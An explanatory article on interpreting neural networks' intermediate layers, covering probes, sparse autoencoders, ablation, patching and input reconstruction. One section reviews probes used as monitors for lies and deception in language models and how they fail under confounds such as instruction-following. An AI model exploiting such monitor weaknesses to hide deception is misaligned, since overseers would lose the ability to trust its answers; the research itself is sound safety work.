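# Explaining the Intermediate Layers of Neural Networks

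## What an intermediate layer is, and what it means to explain one

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through a series of simple mathematical steps called layers. The layers between the input and the output are the intermediate layers, also called hidden layers. Each one produces a list of numbers, its activation, which the next layer takes as its input. Training adjusts the constants inside the layers until the network gives the right outputs on a large set of examples. Nobody chooses or labels what the numbers in the intermediate layers' activations represent.

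ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned constants and performs about 10 billion operations to classify a single picture, according to *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of the field by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018). Those operations are grouped into only about 100 layers, so there are about 100 natural places to stop and examine the computation.

### Cutting a network in two

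Write f_l for the function that layer l computes. A network with L layers is then the composition

f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1

which runs from right to left: apply f_1 to the input x, apply f_2 to the result, and so on up to f_L. The activation at layer l is h_l = f_l(h_{l−1}), starting from h_0 = x. Now cut the network just after layer l. The lower part, f_l ∘ … ∘ f_1, takes the input to h_l. The upper part, f_L ∘ … ∘ f_{l+1}, takes h_l to the answer and has no other access to the input. So h_l contains everything about the input that can still affect the answer, usually along with a good deal that cannot. (Some networks have connections that jump over layers. The cut has to go through those too, and h_l has to include whatever they carry.)

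A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, one intermediate layer of two units, and one output. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For the input x = (2, 1):

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = ReLU(3) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) = ReLU(1) = 1
- y = 2·h1 − h2 = 6 − 1 = 5

The activation is (3, 1), and we can recover the input from it because x1 is half the sum of the two units and x2 is half their difference. This does not always work. For the inputs (1, 2) and (0, 3), x1 − x2 is negative and the ReLU sets it to 0, so both inputs give the activation (3, 0) and the output 6. They can't be distinguished after the intermediate layer. The ReLU is also the reason the layer is worth studying, since without it the two steps would collapse into the single formula y = x1 + 3·x2.

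### What the numbers look like in real networks

Most image classifiers like ResNet are convolutional, which means that a layer applies the same small pattern detector at every place in the picture. The responses of one detector form a grid, called a feature map or channel, with high values where the pattern occurs. ResNet's layers have between 64 and 2,048 channels per pixel, according to Gilpin and colleagues. A layer with 256 channels on a 56-by-56 grid outputs 802,816 numbers for one photograph. Researchers can study all of these together, one channel at a time, or some weighted combination of channels. Terms vary, and Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, use "neuron" for both a single element of a feature map and a unit in an ordinary layer like the one above. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on network internals,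 recounts an early finding by Zeiler and Fergus that the early layers of the image classifier AlexNet detected edges and deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns.

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, and their intermediate state has a different shape. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. Each layer then adds two things to it. An attention module fetches information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer l is a plain sum:

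h_l = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_l + MLP_l)

After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Without its layers, a transformer would go straight from embedding to unembedding and could at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Full-sized models still contain this direct path as one term of the sum.

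The additive form makes it convenient to divide up the credit for an output, but the stream is hard to read. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and every matrix that touches it to match would give a model with identical behaviour. Elhage and colleagues also point out that one MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below therefore outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1, and everything they pass to later layers has to share those dimensions. Layers seem to manage this partly by using small reserved regions of the space. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced a mechanism for suppressing some of the items in a context and found that layers wrote features into low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read. One three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 was enough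 to show the effect.

The state of a transformer at layer l consists of the vectors at all token positions, because attention in later layers can still read from any earlier position. A method that reads only the last position therefore captures only part of the state.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Because single coordinates are poor guides, researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one recognisable property, such as a curve in a picture or a refusal in a conversation. If φ is such a direction, the product φ·h gives the strength of the property in the activation h, and adding some of φ to h should shift the output accordingly. On this view, known as the linear representation hypothesis, every activation is roughly a weighted sum of features, h ≈ α1·φ1 + α2·φ2 + …, with weights that depend on the input. The definition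 of a feature is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider defining it as any function of the input, any property people can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the last definition, which they admit is slightly circular. Other researchers doubt that features are directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) departs from *Toy Models of Superposition* on this assumption, and Barez and colleagues, after reviewing counterexamples, regard linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

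A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but if the angles may be slightly off, the number grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a toy network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When they were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature fully on makes each neighbour look about 31% on. This interference does little harm because rare features seldom occur together, and *From Approximation to Emergence*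 (2026) infers that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions of their own. Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, or respond to several unrelated things. The hypothesis is still unproven for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

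To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the network they want to study. It takes an activation h, computes a much longer list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D(z) is the rebuilt activation and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A person or another language model then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The resulting set of directions, called a dictionary, can be misleading. A feature for "starts with S" may fail to respond to the word "short" because a separate feature for that word has absorbed it. Barez and colleagues also report that dictionaries trained on the same data from different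 random starting points often share fewer than half their features. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a dictionary lists the model's true parts, and they recommend presenting it as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

### Holding, using and understanding

Three questions about a layer are easy to confuse: what information its activation contains, whether later layers use that information, and whether a person can understand the resulting explanation.

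In the tiny network, h2 equals the difference x1 − x2 whenever that difference is positive. If we change the output rule from y = 2·h1 − h2 to y = 2·h1, the intermediate layer does not change and we can still read the difference from h2, but the output no longer depends on h2. Looking at the layer's activations alone would not reveal this change.

What would reveal it is an intervention: altering an activation in the middle of the computation and watching the output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, sort the whole field by whether a method only observes or also intervenes. There are several ways to do it, and for the original network with the input (2, 1) they give:

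- Ablation removes a component. Setting h2 to 0 gives y = 6 instead of 5, so this unit was lowering the answer by 1.
- Steering adds something. Raising h1 by 1 gives y = 7.
- Patching swaps in a value from another run. The input (4, 1) produces h1 = 5, and putting that 5 into the run on (2, 1) gives y = 2·5 − 1 = 9.

Only the part of the network above the cut has to run again. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe patching as three runs. The first uses a clean input that the model gets right, the second uses a corrupted version that it gets wrong, and the third repeats the corrupted run with chosen activations copied from the clean one. If the third run gives the right answer, those activations mattered. Räuker and colleagues describe an equivalent test for ablation, in which removing a neuron that robustly and uniquely detects dogs should make the classifier worse at classifying dogs.

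This is causal evidence, which reading an activation alone can never provide, but it needs careful interpretation because the size of an effect depends on what replaces the removed value (zero, an average, random noise) and on what else has changed. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish two tests. A component is necessary to the extent that performance drops without it, and sufficient to the extent that performance is preserved when everything else is replaced. A component that contributes to a result can still appear unnecessary if the network has another way to produce that result.

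Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. An explanation can give the right outputs and still be unfaithful. The formula y = x1 + 3·x2 gives the correct output of the tiny network whenever both units are above zero, but it misdescribes the computation, because no unit in the network triples x2. "It doubles the sum of the inputs" describes a step the network performs, but it gives 6 for the input (2, 1), where the network gives 5. Some explanations assign importance scores, as a later section does when it divides that 5 among the units and inputs. For these, Barez and colleagues propose comparing the scores with the measured effects of interventions over many inputs.

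Whether a person can follow the explanation is a separate question. For the tiny network, three lines of arithmetic are both faithful and readable. For ResNet, Gilpin and colleagues note that a printout of all 10 billion operations would be complete, but nobody could use it. A usable explanation has to leave things out, and the danger is in how people choose what to omit. Human judges tend to prefer simple descriptions, and Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's warning that relying on their ratings can produce systems that persuade people without being transparent. Eight years later, Barez and colleagues made much the same complaint about current methods. They suggest comparing how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation, instead of asking whether people like it.

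### Processing and representation

Gilpin and colleagues draw another distinction, used in later sections, between explanations of processing and explanations of representation. Explanations of processing answer the question "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?", much like tracing a program's execution step by step. Explanations of representation describe what information the network contains, much like describing a program's data structures. For example, the finding that a layer has a direction for dog snouts is about representation. It becomes part of an explanation of processing only when someone shows how the layers below produce that direction and how it affects the label.

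Much of the best-known work on processing gives input-level explanations, which relate a network's output to its input without describing the activations in between. LIME, a widely used method, varies the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. A saliency map marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Near (2, 1), such a method would correctly show that the tiny network is three times as sensitive to x2 as to x1, but not that the network computes a sum and a difference in between. An internal explanation describes how the input affects the output through the activations.

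### The order of layers and the order of words

The word "sequential" can refer to the order of the layers or to an order in the data. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) uses the word for data whose parts come in an order or over time, such as text or clinical vital signs. Many of the methods it reviews mark which moments of a recording or which words of a sentence influenced a prediction, which doesn't require looking at the layers in turn. A photograph has no first or last part, but a classifier still processes it through its layers in a strict order.

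A transformer's computation is ordered both by layer and by position in the text. A 10-token prompt in a 50-layer model gives a grid of 500 residual-stream vectors, one for each token position after each layer. Moving up the grid follows the computation at one position, and moving across it follows the text. Information passes between positions only through attention, which in models that generate text runs from earlier tokens to later ones. "The model works out the country first and the capital second" could therefore mean that the country appears at a lower layer than the capital, or earlier in the text. When the model writes a long answer, the two orders interleave, because each new token takes another pass through all the layers.

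## Probes: testing what information a layer holds

To find out whether a layer contains a piece of information, researchers try to predict that information from the layer's activations. The small model that makes the prediction is a probe. Most probes are linear, and fitting one takes five steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing done later can change it.
2. Run it on a set of labelled examples (words with their parts of speech, say, or statements marked true or false) and save the activation h_l at layer l for each one.
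3. Fit a linear classifier, p(y | h_l) = softmax(W·h_l + b). It gives each label y a score, which is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Measure how often the classifier is right on examples kept out of step 3.
5. Repeat for every layer with a fresh W and b, and plot accuracy against depth.

For the tiny network from the previous section, with whole-number inputs, a probe for "x1 is larger than x2" could use the score 4·h2 − 2. (With only two labels, only the difference between their scores matters.) The input (2, 1) gives the activation (3, 1), a score of 2 and a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%. The input (1, 2) gives (3, 0), a score of −2 and a probability of 12%. No probe on this layer could recover how far x2 exceeds x1, because the ReLU removes that difference.

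The classifier is kept linear because later layers mostly begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so a linear probe finds information that the next layer could extract in one step. A more powerful probe might extract information that the rest of the network can't use, or compute the answer on its own.

### Accuracy by depth

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. They probed ResNet-50, a version of the image classifier described earlier, for the same labels that the network predicts. The probe on the raw pixels got 99% of photographs wrong. The error rate fell to 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once between blocks, by one percentage point.

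Each probe received one number per channel, and the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048 with depth, so the later probes had more inputs. This can't fully explain the drop in error, because the error also fell steadily among blocks with equal numbers of channels, from 77% to 51% in the longest run of such blocks.

The curve rises even though a layer can only pass on or lose information about the photograph, not add any. The raw pixels therefore contain at least as much information about the label as the last layer does. Alain and Bengio illustrate how information can be present but hard to use with a photograph of a lion printed next to the code of its image file. The code contains more information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the danger in time to escape. The curve rises because the network rearranges information into a form that a weighted sum can use, so a low score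 at an early layer doesn't mean that the information is missing. Training directly pushes only the last layer toward this form, and the steady progress in earlier layers is a by-product.

They also probed a small, untrained classifier of handwritten digits. Its random layers still cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe that reads digits with 98% accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything. The score means little without a baseline, such as the score on an untrained copy of the network.

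### Ruling out what the probe learns for itself

A probe has its own parameters and training data, so it can learn information that the layer doesn't hold. If a layer records only the identity of each word, a flexible enough probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article, and score well on parts of speech even though the layer contains no grammar.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using its vector in ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it occurs. Because these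 tags are random, a probe can only memorise them.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0, so even a linear probe can memorise a good deal. A probe with an intermediate layer of 1,000 units did hardly better on the real tags, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the random ones, which reduced selectivity to 4.5. Shrinking that layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and on the real ones by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, is the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the 1,000-unit probe did better on the random labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

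This correction can reverse the order of two layers on the accuracy-by-depth curve. ELMo's first layer has higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer's selectivity is higher, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe on both the part-of-speech task and the control task.

A control must preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the answer when patched in. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores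 a random positive example above a random negative one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 is a completely reversed ranking). All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and the probe got 74.48% of random tags right. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be the probe's own doing. That seems fair, since a layer that records word identity already contains the information the control task requires.

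*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of learning. Imagine sending the labels of a data set to someone who already has the activations. If 45 tags are equally likely, each label costs log2 45, or about 5.5 bits. A good probe makes this cheaper, because a label to which it gives probability p costs −log2 p bits, which is only 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. To charge for the learning as well, the sender transmits a first batch of labels without a probe, trains a probe on that batch, uses it to encode the next batch, retrains on everything sent so far, and continues to the end. The total is

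description length = t_1·log2 K − Σ_i log2 p_i(labels in batch i+1 | their activations)

where K is the number of possible labels, t_1 is the size of the first batch, and p_i is the probe trained on the first i batches. If a layer sets out parts of speech clearly, the probe becomes good after a few batches and the total is short. Random tags take far longer to learn, so the total stays high even if the probe masters them in the end. The paper reran Hewitt and Liang's experiments with a probe known for its low selectivity, and it reports that description length doesn't need the careful tuning that made their probes selective.

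### Information that the model does not use

Even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether later layers use the information it detects. Testing this requires ablating that information.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They fitted a linear probe, deleted the directions it used from every activation, and fitted a new probe to what was left, repeating this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. (Deleting a direction w of length 1 means replacing each activation h with h − (h·w)w.) They then passed the cleaned activations to BERT's final word-prediction step. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

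| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (commonest label) | Directions deleted | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
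| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe finds phrase starts with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information does not harm BERT's word prediction. Deleting the coarse parts of speech lowers prediction accuracy by 32 points, while deleting the same number of directions at random lowers it by fewer than 5. The last row is weak evidence because it deletes 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random is almost as destructive. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage done by removal across the six properties, but six cases would hardly be enough to establish one. Phrase boundaries did matter slightly when BERT could not see the word it had to predict, as in its training. Deleting phrase ends then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, about a point more than random deletion did.

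Many studies use a simpler version of this test that deletes only one direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a two-coordinate example to explain why this fails. Suppose a layer stores the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second copy just as accurately. The model fails if its later layers rely on the first copy and is unaffected if they rely on the second. The layer still contains y in both cases, so the result can't show whether the model needed y.

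Jiang trained small networks of several designs on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones. When he deleted one direction and refitted the probe, it regained its original accuracy in every case he checked. On the odd-or-even task and a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction removed less than 5% of the networks' accuracy. Deleting directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had, removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while random deletions of equal size removed less than 4%. The networks therefore relied heavily on representations that had seemed unused when only one direction was deleted. In one training run of the tenth combination, the network still solved the task after repeated deletion, even though no linear probe could recover the answer. A linear test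 can't rule out that the information survived in some nonlinear form.

Jiang also compared layers in Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model that learned to track how deeply brackets are nested. A probe read the nesting depth best at layer 11, with 98.8% accuracy, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, where performance fell by about 30 points, with wide variation between training runs. Jiang argues that single deletions measure how fragile a layer is, not what the model needs. Still, the layer where a probe is most accurate is a poor guide to where an intervention will have the most effect.

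Even a thorough removal supports only limited conclusions. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of attention heads, points out that damage from removing a component doesn't identify what information the component carries or why the model needs it. Elazar and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the deleted property back to BERT as an explicit label and retraining the last step. This restored word accuracy for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that removing those relations had also deleted other information.

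Letter counting shows that more recent models can also hold information they fail to use. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families questions such as how many i's there are in "distribution". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most of the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet a linear probe on the word's last token recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, including when the model answered wrongly. The probe was tested only on words absent from its training data, so it could not rely on memorised answers. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe was less accurate at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. Using a lens, a method explained in a later section, the researchers traced part of the failure to the final layers,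 which lowered the probability of the correct count.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the correct answer internally, but the probes alone don't establish that. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so if the layer only recorded which letter is at each position in the word, the probe could do the counting itself.

### Probes for truth and deception

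Much recent work uses probes as monitors that estimate whether a language model's answer is correct or honest. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question would be right from its activations at the first token of the answer. Instead of a linear probe, they used a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Across six models, its predictions were right 68% to 79% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have given 57% to 74%, and the forest's gain over that baseline ranged from 5 points for Gemma 2 9B to 21 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Llama 3 8B, asking the model how confident it was in its answer worked slightly better than the forest.

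In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason at length. By repeatedly deleting directions, they found 20 that encoded deception in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Given Jiang's result, this is a reason to distrust any experiment that deletes "the" deception direction.

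It is less clear how well such probes work on data unlike their training data. Some of the first truth probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on, according to a summary of earlier work in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and that even a mixture of probes did not transfer reliably. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, than probes trained on MMLU questions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to reconcile such findings by proposing that models have truth directions at every level of generality. The training data would then largely determine which one a probe finds.

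Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also blames the training data. The deception probes he examined scored above 0.96 AUROC on clean benchmarks but failed when the data changed. After training on text in varied styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on new styles, in models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but style is only one of the features that can correlate with deception.

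von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, went looking for others. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the same model playing one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the character would believe it. Someone who wants a probe to follow the character's beliefs would score the answers differently.

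On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight earlier probes the researchers tested scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer and no true one followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same instruction, a probe that reads the model's reaction to the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and now tended to rate the lies as more truthful than the true answers. Another fell from 0.862 to 0.438, while two stayed at about 0.9.

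To explain the failures, von Klinski and colleagues built test sets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, (13), breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong one, [11], follows it. Every earlier probe scored below 0.4 on this test except one that gave reversed results in some of the other tests. The probes had evidently been responding largely to whether the model followed instructions. Adding training examples in which the instructions demand a false answer produced a probe that scored 0.976 on the characters under a shared instruction. It also scored 1.000 on the bracket test, but the researchers admit this is unsurprising because they designed its training data to remove that confusion. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed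 all three of their special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

Most of these probes performed best on validation data at a middle layer of the model, a pattern discussed further in a later section.

### Probes on sparse-autoencoder features

If probes fail because they detect the wrong property, building them from features that people can inspect might help. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline came from the front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. They ran activations from Gemma 2 9B through a sparse autoencoder, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a linear probe to those. They compared these probes with five ordinary kinds of classifier on the raw activations.

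The main question was whether someone who already has the ordinary methods would gain anything by adding the autoencoder probe and choosing between them on validation data. With plenty of training examples, that person would have chosen the autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly worse results on average. Adding it also brought no average gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels. In direct comparisons, the autoencoder probe did not help when up to half the training labels were wrong or when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

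An earlier study reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this advantage and attribute it to weak baselines. Autoencoder probes performed best on 2.2% of tasks when they used only the last token of each text, and on 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. The latter figure fell to 8.7% after the researchers gave the raw-activation probes a comparable way to use the whole text.

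A feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms shows how a label can fail on new data. The feature identified the English phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the examples it was based on but too broad for other data.

The features did make some problems with the data easier to spot. On a task of telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, one of the best features responded mainly to punctuation, which revealed that the machine-written samples tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens to see where it scored highest led to the same discovery. Another data set contained sentences labelled for grammaticality, and a vote among three language models suggested that a quarter of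 the labels were wrong. A single feature did clearly better on the mislabelled sentences than an ordinary probe trained on the same faulty labels. So the features may be useful for auditing a data set, even if they rarely make a better probe.

### Using a probe on a single decision

If a lie probe gives a language model's answer a 90% probability of being a lie, the activation at one layer, and usually one token, falls on the same side of a boundary as the lies in the training data. This result can be useful because it may differ from anything the model writes about itself, but how far to trust it depends on how common lies are. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers. If one answer in a hundred is a lie, then out of 1,000 answers the probe flags 9 of the 10 lies and 99 of the 990 honest answers, so only one flag in twelve is correct. The probe's AUROC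 doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common lies are.

The probability also doesn't explain how the model arrived at its answer. It comes from a sum over thousands of coordinates that mean nothing individually, and it doesn't show which words in the prompt or which earlier layers mattered. To find out whether this particular answer depended on what the probe detected, researchers have to change the layer's activations along the probe's direction and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction. Even then, the probe covers only the property that its builders chose and labelled in advance, so it will miss anything else in the layer that the answer depended on.

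## Reconstructing the input from a layer

Reconstruction turns a layer's activation back into an image or a text, which people compare with the original to see what information the activation still contains. Researchers don't have to choose a property in advance, as they do with a probe.

### Searching for a matching image

Inversion starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the network's activation at layer l comes close to a target h_l, taken from a real photograph. If F_l is the part of the network from the input up to layer l, the search minimises

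‖F_l(x) − h_l‖² + λ·R(x)

The first term measures how far the candidate's activation is from the target. R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty on images that don't look like photographs (for example, those whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply), and λ sets its weight.

The regulariser matters because many inputs can produce the same activation. In the tiny network from the first section, (1, 2) and (0, 3) both give the activation (3, 0), as does any other input that adds up to 3 and has x2 at least as large as x1. With a light penalty on x1² + x2² as the regulariser, the search returns roughly (1.5, 1.5) whichever of these inputs produced the activation. This is because the activation fixes the total at 3, and the penalty is smallest when that total is split evenly.

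Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted image classifiers by this kind of search in 2014. Two years later, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network, a decoder, to produce the image in one pass. Unlike the search, a decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by producing the average of all the inputs that share an activation, which looks blurred when the inputs are photographs. If (1, 2) and (0, 3) share an activation and are equally common, that average is (0.5, 2.5).

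Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, write that these early studies found that shallow layers preserve photographic detail and deeper ones preserve more abstract content. They object that these results mix the effects of every layer up to the chosen one with the method's assumptions about what photographs look like.

### Searching for an image that excites a unit

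Feature visualization drops the target photograph and looks for an image that makes one unit respond as strongly as possible. For a direction φ, which may be a single neuron or a learned feature, it maximises

φ·F_l(x) − λ·R(x)

If we do this for h2 in the tiny network and allow only inputs of length 1, we get (0.71, −0.71). This correctly shows that the unit responds when x1 exceeds x2. But if real inputs are never negative, the network would never receive this input.

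In image classifiers the same problem produces strange, repetitive textures, and much of the work since has gone into better regularisers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that earlier methods gave few interpretable images for networks more recent than VGG, a simple convolutional design. It presents a method called MACO, which works on larger networks and also marks where in the image the unit responds. *VITAL* (2025) still found MACO's pictures highly repetitive. It also tested pictures that MACO had made to represent whole classes in ResNet-50. A classifier with no special training on those classes identified the right one for 13% of these pictures, compared with 69% of real photographs. VITAL's pictures are easier to recognise, but the paper acknowledges that all methods, including its own, have trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

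Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied the technique to intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process a picture as a series of patches. They also used it to make adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network, which shows that a strong response doesn't guarantee a meaningful picture. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapted the technique to features inside diffusion models, the image generators that turn noise into a picture in steps.

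*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-made regularisers may add biases unrelated to the network. Two recent methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, avoid these regularisers by searching for a prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures that strongly activate the network. However, these methods lose anything the prompt can't express.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) raises a more basic objection, which is that feature visualizations can be manipulated. The tiny network shows how this is possible. Suppose that real inputs are never negative, and replace h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) with

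h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) + 10·ReLU(−x1)

On every real input the new term is zero, so the network behaves as before. But among inputs of length 1, the one that activates the unit most is now (−1, 0), where h2 is 10. Someone looking at this result would conclude that the unit detects low values of x1, when on real data it still responds to high ones.

Newer regularisers reduce this danger by keeping the search closer to natural images. I don't expect them to remove it, since a modified network could respond to any remaining differences between synthetic images and photographs.

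Real examples avoid the problem. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) illustrates each feature with the image patches that activate it most, because early features often respond to one small patch that would be hard to notice in a whole image. But a description that fits the strongest examples may be too broad, as with the "living room" feature in the last section.

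### ClaDec: a decoder with a reference

When a decoder's picture differs from the original, the layer may have lost something or the decoder may be poor. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, designed a method called ClaDec to separate the two. It works as follows:

1. Freeze a trained classifier and choose a layer.
2. Train a decoder to rebuild each image from that layer's activation.
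3. Build a reference autoencoder, which has the same design but trains its lower layers together with the decoder, purely to rebuild images.
4. Compare the original with both reconstructions. A detail missing from both may be the decoder's fault. A detail that only the reference preserves is one that the classifier's layer failed to pass on in a form the decoder could use.

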